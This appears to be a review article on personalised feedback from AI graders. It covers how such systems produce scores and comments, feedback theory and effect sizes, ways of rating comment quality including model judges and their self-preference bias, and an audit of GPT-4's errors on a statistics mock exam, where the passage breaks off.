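# Personalised Feedback from AI Graders and Student Learning: What Is Known and What Is Unmeasured

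## AI graders, feedback and what counts as learning

An AI grader uses a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, to score student work against criteria and write comments on it. Universities and schools use these systems on essays, short written answers, statistics exercises and computer code. AI graders appeal largely because an instructor with several hundred students rarely has time to write comments for each one. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) observe in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* that large courses often rely instead on feedback to the whole class or marking by fellow students. Older software did little to help. Most of it chose from prewritten messages, as Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, whereas a language model can write a new comment for every answer.

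An AI grader produces a grade and comments. The grade is the number, letter or level it gives the work, whether or not that counts towards a final mark. The comments are written feedback on what is right, what is wrong and what to do next. It is harder to determine whether the comments help students learn than whether students like them or can use them to repair a draft, and the answers to these questions often differ.

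### From a submission to a grade and comments

Before students submit any work, a teacher writes the task and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points or levels for each, and often a model answer. When a submission arrives, ordinary software combines these documents with the student's text and adds standing instructions at the front about tone, role and output format. The language model continues this combined text, called the prompt, piece by piece, usually producing a score for each criterion and a paragraph or two of comments. The software then extracts, totals and stores the scores. Some systems show the result to the student at once. Others send it to a human marker, who accepts, edits or rejects the comments before the student sees them. This arrangement is called AI-mediated feedback.

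Herklotz and colleagues used StudyLabs, a platform that sends comments straight to students, for a mock statistics exam at LMU Munich in January 2024. For each of 38 exercises, the platform sent the task, the correct answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's solution to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Seventy students took part and received 2,389 pieces of feedback.

Designers can request the score and the comments together or separately. When one request produces both, a misreading of the answer can spoil both. Stahl and colleagues (2024), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, tried both methods on school essays with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Human raters preferred the comments the model wrote when it did not also have to produce a score, but they rated only 24 texts, so this is only weak evidence.

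In an invented example, a first-year economics course sets a six-point question: "The government collects a £1 tax from sellers on every packet of cigarettes, and smokers cut back very little when the price goes up. Who bears the tax, and why?"

Economists distinguish between the party that hands a tax to the government and the party that ends up poorer because of it. The burden falls mostly on whichever side of the market responds less to price. If *Ed* is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *Es* is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer, then buyers bear about *Es* / (*Es* + *Ed*) of a small tax. For example, if *Ed* is 0.2 and *Es* is 0.8, buyers bear 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%. A £1 tax would then raise the price by about 80p, and sellers would absorb the other 20p.

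One student writes: "Sellers have to pay the tax to the government, so it falls on them. They might raise the price a little, but then people would buy fewer cigarettes, so most of the £1 comes out of the sellers' profits." The AI grader gives this answer 2 out of 6.

| Criterion | Points available | Points given | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates who hands over the tax from who bears it | 2 | 1 | Sees that sellers can raise the price, but treats the law as settling the matter |
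| Explains that the split depends on how both sides respond to price | 2 | 1 | Mentions the buyers' response and leaves out the sellers' |
| Applies this to cigarettes | 2 | 0 | Puts most of the burden on the wrong side |

A specific comment on the answer might read, "You write that people would buy fewer cigarettes if the price went up. According to the question, they cut back very little. A seller can therefore add most of the £1 to the price and lose few customers. Rewrite your last sentence with that in mind." A generic comment might read, "Good start! You show some understanding of the topic. To improve, develop your reasoning and make fuller use of key concepts." The generic comment is accurate, but it would also fit half the other answers, or a history essay.

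### Three meanings of "personalised"

Developers and researchers describe the output of AI graders as personalised, and the word covers three different things.

In its weakest sense, "personalised" means that the model wrote the comment about the student's own submission. The specific comment on the cigarette tax qualifies, although it would suit any student who had made the same mistake. Herklotz and colleagues use the word mainly in this sense. Kinder and colleagues (2025) in effect used "adaptive" the same way. In their trial, as Chen and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 responded to each trainee teacher's own paragraph, while the comparison group all read the same expert-written text.

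In a more demanding sense, feedback is personalised when it draws on the student's past work. A comment might then read, "As in your answer on the minimum wage last month, you stop at what the law lays down." To produce such comments, the system has to keep earlier submissions and include them, or a summary of them, in the prompt.

Feedback can also be personalised to fit a description of the student, such as their year of study, first language, earlier results or confidence. In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, a review of more than 100 publications, Shute (2008) suggests immediate and explicit correction for low-achieving students. She prefers hints for high achievers, and thinks that simply marking an answer right or wrong may sometimes be enough for them.

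A single product can mix all three senses. The standing instructions in StudyLabs told the model to use the chat history and previous feedback, and to fit its explanations to the student's level of understanding. But Herklotz and colleagues list no description of the student among the material the platform submitted with each answer. Without one, a model can only infer the student's level from what the student writes.

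Shute doubted that each step up in personalisation teaches students more. Elaborate diagnosis of a student's errors takes a lot of resources and is often incomplete and sometimes wrong, and she concluded that the benefit may not justify the resources. In her review, she treated the idea that feedback works better when it adapts to the learner as a hypothesis for future research.

### Why comments should help

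The usual starting point is the model in *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007). The paper defines feedback broadly, as information about a person's performance or understanding, whether it comes from a teacher, a classmate, a book or the person's own checking. Its purpose is to close the gap between what a student can do now and a goal. Students can close that gap by working harder or finding a better method, but also by lowering the goal or giving up on it, which is one way feedback can backfire.

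Hattie and Timperley argue that good feedback answers three questions: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? In the tax example, the goal is to explain who bears a tax and why. The scores and the remark about smokers show how the student is doing. "Rewrite your last sentence" gives a next step, but only for the same answer.

They also distinguish four levels at which feedback can work, and the same student could get a comment at any of them.

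| Level | What the feedback is about | Possible comment on the tax answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether this piece of work is right, and what it lacks | "Smokers bear most of this tax, because they cut back very little." |
| Process | The method behind the work | "Before you decide who bears a tax, compare how easily each side can change what it buys or sells." |
| Self-regulation | How students check and steer their own work | "You know the difference between paying a tax and bearing it. Check whether your conclusion respects it." |
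| Self | The student as a person | "You're a natural economist!" |

Hattie and Timperley regard comments about the self as the least effective, since they contain almost nothing to act on. Comments on process and self-regulation help deep understanding most. Corrections at the task level can be powerful, but their benefit often stays with the task. Hattie and Timperley cite a 1998 study by Thompson in which students improved on the questions that had received feedback but did not apply what they had learned to other questions. They add that a stream of very detailed corrections can push students into trial and error, focused on the immediate goal rather than the method. These findings are relevant to the specific comment above, which is good by most standards but almost wholly at the task level.

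Feedback does most for students who have misunderstood something, like the one in the example, and little for students who know nothing about taxes and need teaching first.

Shute's more practical review covers formative feedback, which is meant to change how a learner thinks or acts in order to improve learning. She says it should combine verification (whether the answer is right) with elaboration (why, and how to improve it). It should be specific, focus on the work, and come in small pieces after the student has tried the task. She advises against comparisons with classmates and recommends little praise and caution with overall grades, which in some experiments cancelled the benefit of the comments given with them. Even then, feedback works only if the student needs it, gets it in time, and is able and willing to use it.

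Two findings in Shute's review are important for AI graders. In an experiment on verbal analogies, Phye and Sanders (1994) gave some students general advice and others the correct answer. Students who saw the correct answer did clearly better on a retention test, but there was no significant difference on a transfer task, which required them to use the skill on new problems. Shute also reports evidence that delayed feedback may serve transfer better than immediate feedback, though she thinks the point needs more research. The speed of AI graders, one of their main attractions, may therefore be no advantage for transfer.

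### Comparison groups and effect sizes

To find out whether comments helped, a researcher has to know how students would have done without them. Students improve over a term anyway, and those who choose to open their feedback are probably keener than those who ignore it. The standard remedy is to decide at random, as if by coin toss, which students get the comments and which go into a comparison group without them. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of keen and reluctant students, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is most likely due to the comments.

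What a comparison group receives matters as much as how the group was formed, because it is much easier for AI feedback to outperform an instruction to revise than an expert's explanation. Among the trials that Chen and colleagues summarise, one comparison group received only an instruction to revise, another the usual error messages from a programming tool, and another an expert's model explanation.

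Researchers report the difference between two groups as an effect size, usually written *d*, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). Suppose 100 students are randomly split into two groups of 50, and only one group gets AI comments. On a later test out of 20, the group with comments averages 13 and the other averages 12, with a standard deviation of 4. Then *d* = (13 − 12) / 4 = 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the students with comments scored above the average of those without, compared with 50% if the comments had no effect.

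This difference could be due to chance. Even if the comments did nothing, two groups of 50 students would differ by at least this much about one time in five. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. A simple trial needs about 250 students in each group to be likely to detect an effect of 0.25.

Study design alone can change the measured effect of feedback. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 435 studies of feedback in education. The average effect was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in studies that only compared students' scores before and after feedback. The second figure probably includes progress that the students would have made without feedback.

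### How often feedback does harm

The result that should make anyone cautious about feedback is 30 years old. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. On average feedback improved performance, with *d* = 0.41. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Sampling error could not account for this, and neither could the difference between positive and negative feedback. (Hattie and Timperley, retelling the same review, give 470 effects, a mean of 0.38 and 32% negative. The conclusion is the same.)

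Shute and other later reviewers take from Kluger and DeNisi the explanation that feedback tends to fail when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. The breakdown that Hattie and Timperley reproduce fits this. Feedback had an average effect of 0.47 when it posed little threat to self-esteem and 0.08 when the threat was high. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, against 0.34 for feedback without it. These are comparisons between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the gaps, and many of the studies took place outside classrooms.

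Two more results in that breakdown have opposite implications for AI graders. Computer feedback had a larger average effect than other feedback (0.41 against 0.23), though the programs dated from before 1996. The average effect was close to zero (0.03) on very complex tasks and 0.55 on simple ones. Essay writing is not a simple task, and it is one of the two areas, along with programming, where researchers have mostly tried AI feedback.

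Later work is more favourable to feedback but still finds negative effects. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.48 after excluding extreme values, and 17% of all the effects they collected were negative. Feedback that explained errors and how to avoid them reached 0.99, while rewards and punishments reached only 0.24. The 0.99 rests on 42 effects, and they found signs that low or negative results were less likely to be published, so the true averages are probably lower. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, report an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions that gave feedback through digital tools. They found that even telling students only whether an answer was right or wrong was better than giving no feedback.

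We therefore can't infer much about a particular AI grader from an average of 0.4 or 0.5. Its comments could help, as most feedback does, or do harm, as a sizeable minority does, and the only way to find out is to measure the students' work.

### Four outcomes

Researchers who study AI feedback measure four different things that are easily confused. Satisfaction is whether students report that the comments were useful, clear or motivating. Rated quality is how well the comments score when experts or another language model judge them against a checklist. Revision gain is the improvement from the first to the second draft of the same work. Later unaided performance is how well students do on a new task or test without the feedback tool, and it is the closest of the four to learning.

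Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word learning for relatively permanent changes that survive a period of disuse and carry over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it can understate or overstate learning. In a 1969 experiment by Stelmach, people practised climbing a ladder with either long or short rests. Those with short rests climbed fewer rungs in training because they were tired, but had caught up by a later test. Practising one thing over and over, on the other hand, usually improves performance on the day, while spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. Learners tend to take a good practice session as a sign that they have learned, which is a reason to treat their satisfaction with care.

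Revising a draft is a form of practice, but the student does it with the comments still on the screen. Suppose the economics student gives the specific comment five stars, and an expert also rates it highly because it names the error and points to a next step. She replaces her last sentence with "Smokers hardly cut back, so sellers can add most of the £1 to the price and smokers bear most of the tax", and her score rises from 2 to 5. Two weeks later she takes a test without the tool. One question describes a city that charges landlords £50 a month for every flat they let, in a year when the number of flats cannot change. She is asked who bears the tax, and she wrongly answers that tenants do, because landlords will add it to the rent.

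This is wrong. Landlords cannot withdraw flats from the market, so *Es* and the tenants' share are both zero, and the landlords bear the whole tax. She took from the comment that sellers pass taxes on. That was true of cigarettes, so she could write an almost perfect second draft without comparing the two sides of the market. The process-level comment in the table above leaves more of the work to her, so it might have led to a weaker second draft but a better answer about the landlords. A trial that stopped at the second draft would then have ranked the less useful comment higher.

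The later test also needs careful design, because another cigarette question the next morning would mostly test whether she remembers the correction. The landlord question two weeks later tests whether she can still apply the idea, and to a new case.

A real trial found very different effects on these outcomes. Meyer and colleagues (2024), whose study Chen and colleagues summarise, asked 459 Grade 10 students who were learning English to write argumentative essays. They randomly assigned the students to revise with either comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already well behind the best models by then, or only a general instruction to revise. All the students then wrote a second essay on a new topic. A scoring program trained on expert-rated essays marked the work. The comments had a very large advantage in students' ratings of usefulness (*d* = 1.19), but a much smaller one on the revised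 essay (0.19). The advantage on the new essay was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that the comments taught nothing, because a simple trial would need more than 900 students in each group to detect an effect of 0.13 reliably, about four times as many as this one had.

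## How the quality of feedback is judged

Rating comments is much quicker than testing students, because a researcher needs only the students' work, the comments and someone to read them. Ratings are useful up to a point, since a comment that misreads a student's answer is unlikely to help. But researchers who rely on ratings alone have to assume that students learn more from higher-rated comments, which very few studies have tested.

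### Who does the rating

Experts, usually teachers or researchers, score each comment against a rubric that lists the features of good feedback. They see the question, the student's answer and the comment, ideally without knowing who wrote the comment. They do not normally meet the student, so they have to guess what she already knew and whether she would have understood the advice.

Students answer a few questions about the comments they received, such as whether the comments were useful or fair. A student knows which part of a comment confused her, but she has trouble spotting a wrong correction because she got the question wrong herself. She has also usually seen only one comment, so she has nothing to compare it with.

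A language model can also rate feedback if a researcher gives it the rubric, question, answer and comment in a prompt and asks for scores. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the comments on 10,235 programming submissions, a task few experts would agree to do by hand.

Experts differ in what they want from feedback. In *Which Feedback Is More Effective?*, Cavalcanti, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 450 comments on 30 essays in the style of Brazil's university entrance exam. Some comments came from a plain prompt and others from prompts that drew on theories of feedback, including Hattie and Timperley's three questions. When five teachers rated the comments, no prompt was best for everyone. Each teacher's preference depended strongly on their own knowledge and beliefs about feedback.

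### Measuring agreement

The usual check on ratings is to have two judges score the same comments independently. The percentage on which they agree is a poor guide, because two people who tick "good" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

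*Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with a teacher's on 150 comments that GPT-3.5 had written for students who asked for help in a programming course at Aalto University in Finland. An experienced programming teacher had already judged whether each comment mentioned every real problem in the student's code, and GPT-4 was then asked the same question. The teacher said yes to 82 comments and GPT-4 to 113, and they agreed on 75% of the comments. Two judges who said yes at those rates, but at random, would agree on about 52% (both yes on 41%, both no on 11%). Kappa, calculated from these figures, is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.48.

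The teacher and GPT-4 also judged whether each comment mentioned at least one real problem. They agreed on 85% of the comments, but kappa was only 0.22. The teacher said yes for 127 of the 150 comments, so a judge who always said yes would have agreed with the teacher about as often.

For ordered scores such as 0, 1 and 2, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which bigger disagreements count for more. With quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. By convention, values from 0.2 to 0.4 are called "fair" and values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who share a mistaken idea of good feedback can still have a kappa of 1.

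Even people who use the same rubric can disagree badly. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Scarlatos and colleagues in which two people scored the same 50 tutoring replies, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.15.

### OpenAI's o1 against nine teaching assistants

Chen and colleagues' own study, from August 2026, is one of the more careful comparisons of AI and human comments. It used 90 past answers to 15 questions from an introductory Python course at a large US university. Each question asked students to describe in plain English what a few lines of code did overall. Nine teaching assistants (TAs) each commented on 30 answers, so every answer received three human comments. The OpenAI model o1, from late 2024, commented on all 90. The TAs had no deadline and received much the same short instructions as o1, which covered the five criteria in the rubric. Each criterion is worth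 0, 1 or 2 points, so a comment can score up to 10.

| Criterion | What earns 2 points | Kappa, two people | Kappa, a person and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Credits something important that the student got right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Identification | States an important error or omission explicitly | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Guidance | Gives clear, specific advice that is likely to improve the answer or the student's understanding | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
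| Concealment | Gives away nothing that the student does not already understand | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Conversationality | Speaks to the student directly and clearly, in a few sentences | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |

Three of the researchers scored all 360 comments without knowing which ones came from o1. They practised on three batches of 20, discussing their disagreements after each, and then scored the rest alone. The final score on each criterion is the median of the three. The kappas for conversationality are low, again because the ratings are lopsided. Almost every comment got 2 points, and any two of the researchers gave the same score more than 90% of the time.

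On these human ratings, o1 averaged 8.50 and the TAs averaged 7.91. Individual TAs ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and only two of the nine averaged higher than o1. About 79% of o1's comments scored 8 or more, compared with 62% of the TAs'. Every TA sometimes wrote a better comment than o1 did on the same answer, but o1 was more consistent.

The best TA was also a co-instructor on the course, with an interest in teaching methods. The weakest tended to write "Incorrect answer" and then give the correct one. That TA had done a lot of right-or-wrong marking of code, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the habit carried over. The number of semesters of experience made no visible difference.

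Parts of the study's design probably helped o1. The researchers chose it after comparing three models on 15 of the answers. They also finished the rubric after the TAs had written their comments but before o1 wrote its own, so o1's instructions matched the rubric slightly better. The raters were also the people who designed the rubric. These advantages do not look large enough to mean that o1's comments were poor, but the gap between it and the average TA is only about 0.6 points out of 10.

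### The tax comments under the rubric

Such a score can hide differences like the one between the two comments on the cigarette tax. The specific comment explained why sellers could pass on most of the tax, while the generic one offered only vague praise and advice.

| Criterion | Specific comment | Generic comment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 0 | 1 | The specific comment gives no credit for seeing that sellers can raise the price. The generic one praises vaguely. |
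| Identification | 2 | 0 | Only the specific comment names the mistake. |
| Guidance | 2 | 0 | "Develop your reasoning" gives her nothing to act on. |
| Concealment | 0 | 2 | The specific comment supplies the missing step. The generic one has nothing to give away. |
| Conversationality | 2 | 2 | Both are short and speak to her directly. |
| Total | 6 | 5 | |

The scores differ by one point between the comment that tells the student what she got wrong and the one general enough to fit a history essay. A more lenient rater might give the specific comment a point for concealment, since the student still has to draw the conclusion about smokers herself, but the totals would still be close.

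Chen and colleagues found that a 0 on any one criterion made a comment unacceptable, whatever its total score, so both of these comments fail by that rule. They also suggest giving the most weight to guidance. They think concealing the answer matters on a first attempt, but much less once a student is stuck, when a direct explanation may be better.

A comment that did well on all five might read, "You're right that sellers can put the price up. But you assume they would lose a lot of customers if they did. Check that against the question, then decide again who ends up paying." This would score close to 10 and leave the student to do more of the thinking. She might also do better on the later question about landlords, but the score doesn't measure that.

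### How the comparisons have changed

Earlier studies were less favourable to AI. Steiss, Tate and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing*, compared comments from GPT-3.5 with comments from 16 experienced educators on 200 history essays by Californian students in grades 6 to 12. The educators had three hours of training and spent roughly 20 to 25 minutes on each essay, including the training time. A research team rated the comments on five scales, each from 1 to 5, and kappa between raters was 0.71 to 0.84 on the sample scored twice.

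| Scale | Educators | GPT-3.5 | Effect size (*d*) in favour of educators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the criteria for the essay | 3.40 | 3.64 | −0.22 |
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.41 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Concentrates on what matters most | 3.92 | 3.09 | 0.82 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

Raters scored GPT-3.5's comments as less accurate on better essays. The average accuracy score was 4.42 on the weakest essays and 3.31 on the strongest, while the educators' average fell only from 4.75 to 4.41. The raters were not told which comments were GPT-3.5's, but they could often tell from the style, so their opinion of AI might explain some of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the educators.

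On a scale like this, a serious miss can lower a comment's score only slightly, as one pair of comments from the study shows. A student had written that Rosa Parks handed out flyers for the Montgomery bus boycott. The educator asked the student to check the source and suggested that Jo Ann Robinson and her students had handed them out. GPT-3.5, which also had the sources, missed the error and asked the student to explain what was on the flyers. Its comment scored only one point lower for accuracy.

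Dai and colleagues (2024), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, compared comments from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructors' comments on 103 project proposals from a postgraduate data science course. GPT-4 usually agreed with the instructor about whether a topic was suitable, but agreement was low on the other four aspects, which included novelty and clarity. A human assessor approved 90% of GPT-4's comments on things the instructor had not mentioned.

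Dai and colleagues also checked which kinds of feedback were present. About 94% of GPT-4's comments dealt with the goal of the work (Hattie and Timperley's "where am I going?"), compared with 6% of the instructors' comments. But an instructor may leave out the goal because the class already knows it. Chen and colleagues point out that the human comments shown in this study and some others were much shorter than the AI ones, which may explain much of the difference. In their own data, longer comments tended to score higher, but with only nine TAs and one model, the trend could be due to chance.

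Together, these studies don't establish that AI has overtaken human markers, because the markers and the tasks differed as well as the models. The models have improved a great deal, and o1 is now an old model. But Steiss and colleagues used trained educators with plenty of time, while Chen and colleagues used TAs with a page of instructions. Commenting on a one-sentence description of code is also easier than commenting on an essay.

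A rubric is also not much help in choosing between tutors if nearly every comment passes. Niousha and colleagues compared two GPT-4 tutors used in different years of a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. On each of eight measures of teaching quality, between 88% and 100% of each tutor's comments met the standard, and most of the differences between the tutors were small. But with the newer tutor, the share of each comment that visibly influenced the student's next edit was 9 to 21 percentage points higher. This comparison is far from conclusive, because the students were from different years and GPT-4.1 judged both the comments and the edits.

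### When a model is the judge

In the study by Koutcheme and colleagues, GPT-4 judged feedback more leniently than a teacher did. The teacher found 78 of the 150 comments free of invented problems, while GPT-4 passed 106. This is because a judge can only tell that a comment has missed a bug if it can find the bug itself, so a model that would have made the same mistake will pass the comment. Koutcheme and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was not reliable enough to approve individual comments before students saw them, though it could help to compare models or prompts over many comments.

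Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 to judge comments written by several models, including GPT-4 itself. It rated about 70% of the comments by GPT-3.5 and by a small open model as meeting all three criteria, compared with 99% of its own. GPT-4 was the strongest of these models, so it probably deserved to come first, but the 99% is hard to take at face value because GPT-4 was grading its own work.

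Chen and colleagues also had o1 score all 360 comments with the same rubric, and found self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate text by itself or similar models too highly. o1 scored its own comments higher than the human raters had, particularly on acknowledgment, identification and concealment. It scored the TAs' comments lower than the human raters had, particularly on acknowledgment and guidance.

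This bias probably comes from familiarity. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that model judges give higher scores to more predictable text, meaning text to which they assign a higher probability. A model's own writing is very predictable to it, as is the writing of other models with similar training data, so switching to a different judge may not remove the bias.

I would add one caution about the measurement itself.

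Chen and colleagues tested one judge, o1, on its own comments, so they cannot fully tell whether it preferred familiar text or certain features its comments happened to have, such as working through every point in the instructions. o1 also disagreed with the human raters about the TAs' comments, where self-preference could not be the cause. It rated TA 7 and TA 6 about equal, though the human raters thought TA 7 (9.63) far better than TA 6 (7.03). It also preferred TA 6 to TA 4, whom the human raters had placed second of the nine.

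Researchers can trust a model's scores most when experts have rated a sample of the same comments, which shows how far the model's scores differ from the experts' and in which direction. That sample is often very small; Niousha and colleagues, for example, checked GPT-4.1 against two people on 20 exchanges.

### Students as judges

Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), in *Can students judge like experts?*, compared students' and experts' ratings of the same comments. They collected 979 comments, some by people and some by AI, and 472 science and engineering students took part. By the experts' rubric, the AI and human comments were of similar quality, and both were weak on helping students plan and check their own work. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they found the provider, and much less on the quality of the comment. This held across levels of study, genders and subjects.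 Glessmer's blog post about the study, *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2025)*, adds that students could recognise poor comments from people but were less critical of poor comments from AI.

In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) also looked at what people did with the comments. They gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany a flawed learning goal for a maths lesson. Each trainee received one comment on it, chosen at random from a set of 30: ten by ChatGPT-4, ten by experts and ten by fellow students. Without knowing who had written the comment, the trainees rated it and then rewrote the goal with the comment still on the screen.

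Trainees carried out more of the suggestions when researchers had rated the comments higher in quality. The trainees' own ratings had no detectable relationship with what they carried out, and they rated AI comments more highly if they thought a person had written them. The analysis covers only 160 of the trainees and explains about a tenth of the variation. The task was also to follow the comment's suggestions, not to write the best possible goal. Still, the result is some evidence in favour of expert ratings over student ratings.

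Niousha and colleagues found that students' ratings of helpfulness were more closely related to what the students did with the comments than to the rubric scores. But the top rating was "helpful, all fixed", so students whose code now worked had an obvious reason to choose it. Niousha and colleagues do not claim that the ratings reflect learning.

### Do better-rated comments teach more?

There are decent reasons to expect feedback that meets Chen and colleagues' criteria to help students learn. They took the criteria from research on feedback, some of which measured learning. The criterion on conversational language, for instance, comes from experiments in which students remembered and applied more from text that addressed them as "you".

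Even if evidence supports each criterion separately, the total score may not predict learning, and the value of some criteria depends on the student and the goal. In the Phye and Sanders experiment that Shute reviewed, students who saw the correct answer did better on a retention test than students who got general advice. A rater who preferred feedback that doesn't reveal the answer would have ranked the general advice higher.

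No published trial seems to have randomly given students comments of different rated quality and then tested the students later on new work, without help. A few studies come close.

*Algorithmic feedback vs. human feedback* (Peñaranda, 2026) is the study that most favours the assumption that better comments teach more. In biology, chemistry and calculus courses, 126 undergraduates received comments on a draft from either a language model or an instructor. Experts rated the instructors' comments as more accurate and easier to act on, and the students who received them also scored higher on a transfer task. However, the two groups' comments also differed in length, speed and source, among other things, and any of these differences could explain the gap in scores.

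Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, come closer to linking individual ratings to individual results, although they studied conversations rather than comments on marked work. They randomly assigned 165 physics students to discuss either their own wrong answers or the history of physics with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and warned them that it could be wrong up to 40% of the time. Among the 141 students they analysed, those who discussed their wrong answers scored 73% on a test straight afterwards, and those who discussed history scored 63%. The researchers also compared experts' annotations of the conversations with students' answers on the same concept before and after. They found initial evidence that the improvement did not depend on whether the AI had been correct.

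If that result holds up, it is a problem for any rubric that includes accuracy. The students had to explain their reasoning before the AI replied, which may account for much of the result. They may also have noticed the errors because of the warning. Students who read a confident comment from an AI grader don't have a conversation and usually aren't warned, so the result may not apply to them. The students rated 91% of the conversations as helpful, so their ratings vary very little, which makes it hard to predict learning from them.

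Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested feedback about a learner's own error, a feature that most rubrics reward. They taught 400 adults to set up equations for fencing problems. After a mistake, some saw a standard explanation of the correct answer, and others saw the same explanation plus two or three sentences about their own error, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The added sentences should earn points for identification on Chen and colleagues' rubric, but Asher and colleagues found no evidence that they improved scores on a test at the end of the session.

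A third group worked through their mistakes with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked questions. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the people who read explanations. That fits the concealment criterion, but the tutoring also took nearly twice as long and involved more practice. Nobody rated the quality of the explanations or the tutoring.

These results do not show that ratings are worthless, because when raters agree only moderately, noise will hide part of any real link with learning. Detecting the rest would take a large trial. The design would be fairly simple, since researchers could randomly assign comments of varying quality, as Jacobsen and colleagues did, and add a later test. Chen and colleagues had four rated comments for each of their 90 answers, but the answers came from past courses, so they had no students to test.

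## Wrong, generic and biased comments

In an audit, researchers study the text of an AI grader's comments but not students. They count the comments with a particular fault, or they change one detail of the prompt and see how the comments change. An audit can find problems that a rubric score hides, such as the historical error that GPT-3.5 missed in the essay on the Montgomery bus boycott.

### Seven kinds of fault

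The student in the cigarette tax example was right that sellers might raise the price, but wrong that most of the £1 would come out of their profits. An AI grader could give her poor feedback in at least seven ways.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| False error | "You say sellers might raise the price. They can't, because the tax is fixed by law." |
| Missed error | "Your argument about profits is sound. Next time, add a diagram." |
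| Advice that would make the work worse | "Cut the sentence about the price and say more about the law." |
| Comment that fits any essay | "Add more detail and finish with a stronger conclusion." |
| Answer given away | "Write that smokers bear most of the tax because they cut back very little." |
| Unearned praise | "Excellent grasp of who bears a tax!" |
| Excessive length | Four paragraphs on the theory of taxation, with the point about smokers in the last one |

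An auditor needs to know some economics to notice that the feedback flagged a false error and missed a real one. Bad advice can be harder to spot because it may contain no false statement. If the student followed the advice to cut her sentence about the price, she would lose the one good idea in her answer. The faults also overlap, since praise for her grasp of the topic implies that she made no mistake.

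Chen and colleagues collected comments on students' descriptions of Python code. One student described a function that prints two numbers in order, but went through it line by line, which the task forbade. The student also used the word "input" for a value passed to the function. The comment began "Super close!" and asked the student to think about whether the function asks for user input. It addressed the minor wording issue and missed the main problem, the line-by-line description. The raters gave it 0 for identifying an issue and 0 for guidance.

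Length is the hardest fault to define. The rubric gives an "overly long" comment 0 for conversationality but sets no word limit. The TA who wrote the longest comments averaged 83 words and scored 7.80 out of 10. o1 averaged 61 words and scored 8.50, while another TA averaged 22 words and scored 8.23. Extra words are a fault when they make the useful part of a comment hard to find, and a word count doesn't show whether they do.

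### Errors on a statistics mock exam

Herklotz and colleagues checked all 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on the mock exam in Munich. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it wrote them. The team member who marks the course's real exam read the comments and flagged errors, and a colleague then checked the flagged comments. They disagreed about eight and changed five. Because the colleague checked only flagged comments, the count omits any errors the first reader missed.

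The study defined an error as anything that might mislead or confuse a student in a first statistics course, even a wrongly translated word. By that definition, 167 comments (7.0%) contained at least one error.

| Student's answer | Comments | Comments with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Incorrect | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |
| All | 2,389 | 167 | 7.0% |

The average student received 34 comments, two or three of which contained an error. Most of the erroneous comments were on wrong answers, where students most need a good explanation.

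Almost two-fifths of the errors came from just two of the 38 exercises. In one, students had to read quartiles from a new table. GPT-4 kept going back to an earlier table, and in 34 comments it gave students wrong information about their quartiles. In the other, students used an equation to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and from whether it had children (1 for yes, 0 for no). In 30 comments GPT-4 treated the yes-or-no variable as the number of children. One of these comments set out the sum for a household with two children and an income of 2,700 euros:

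259.02 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.72 × 2 = 945.36

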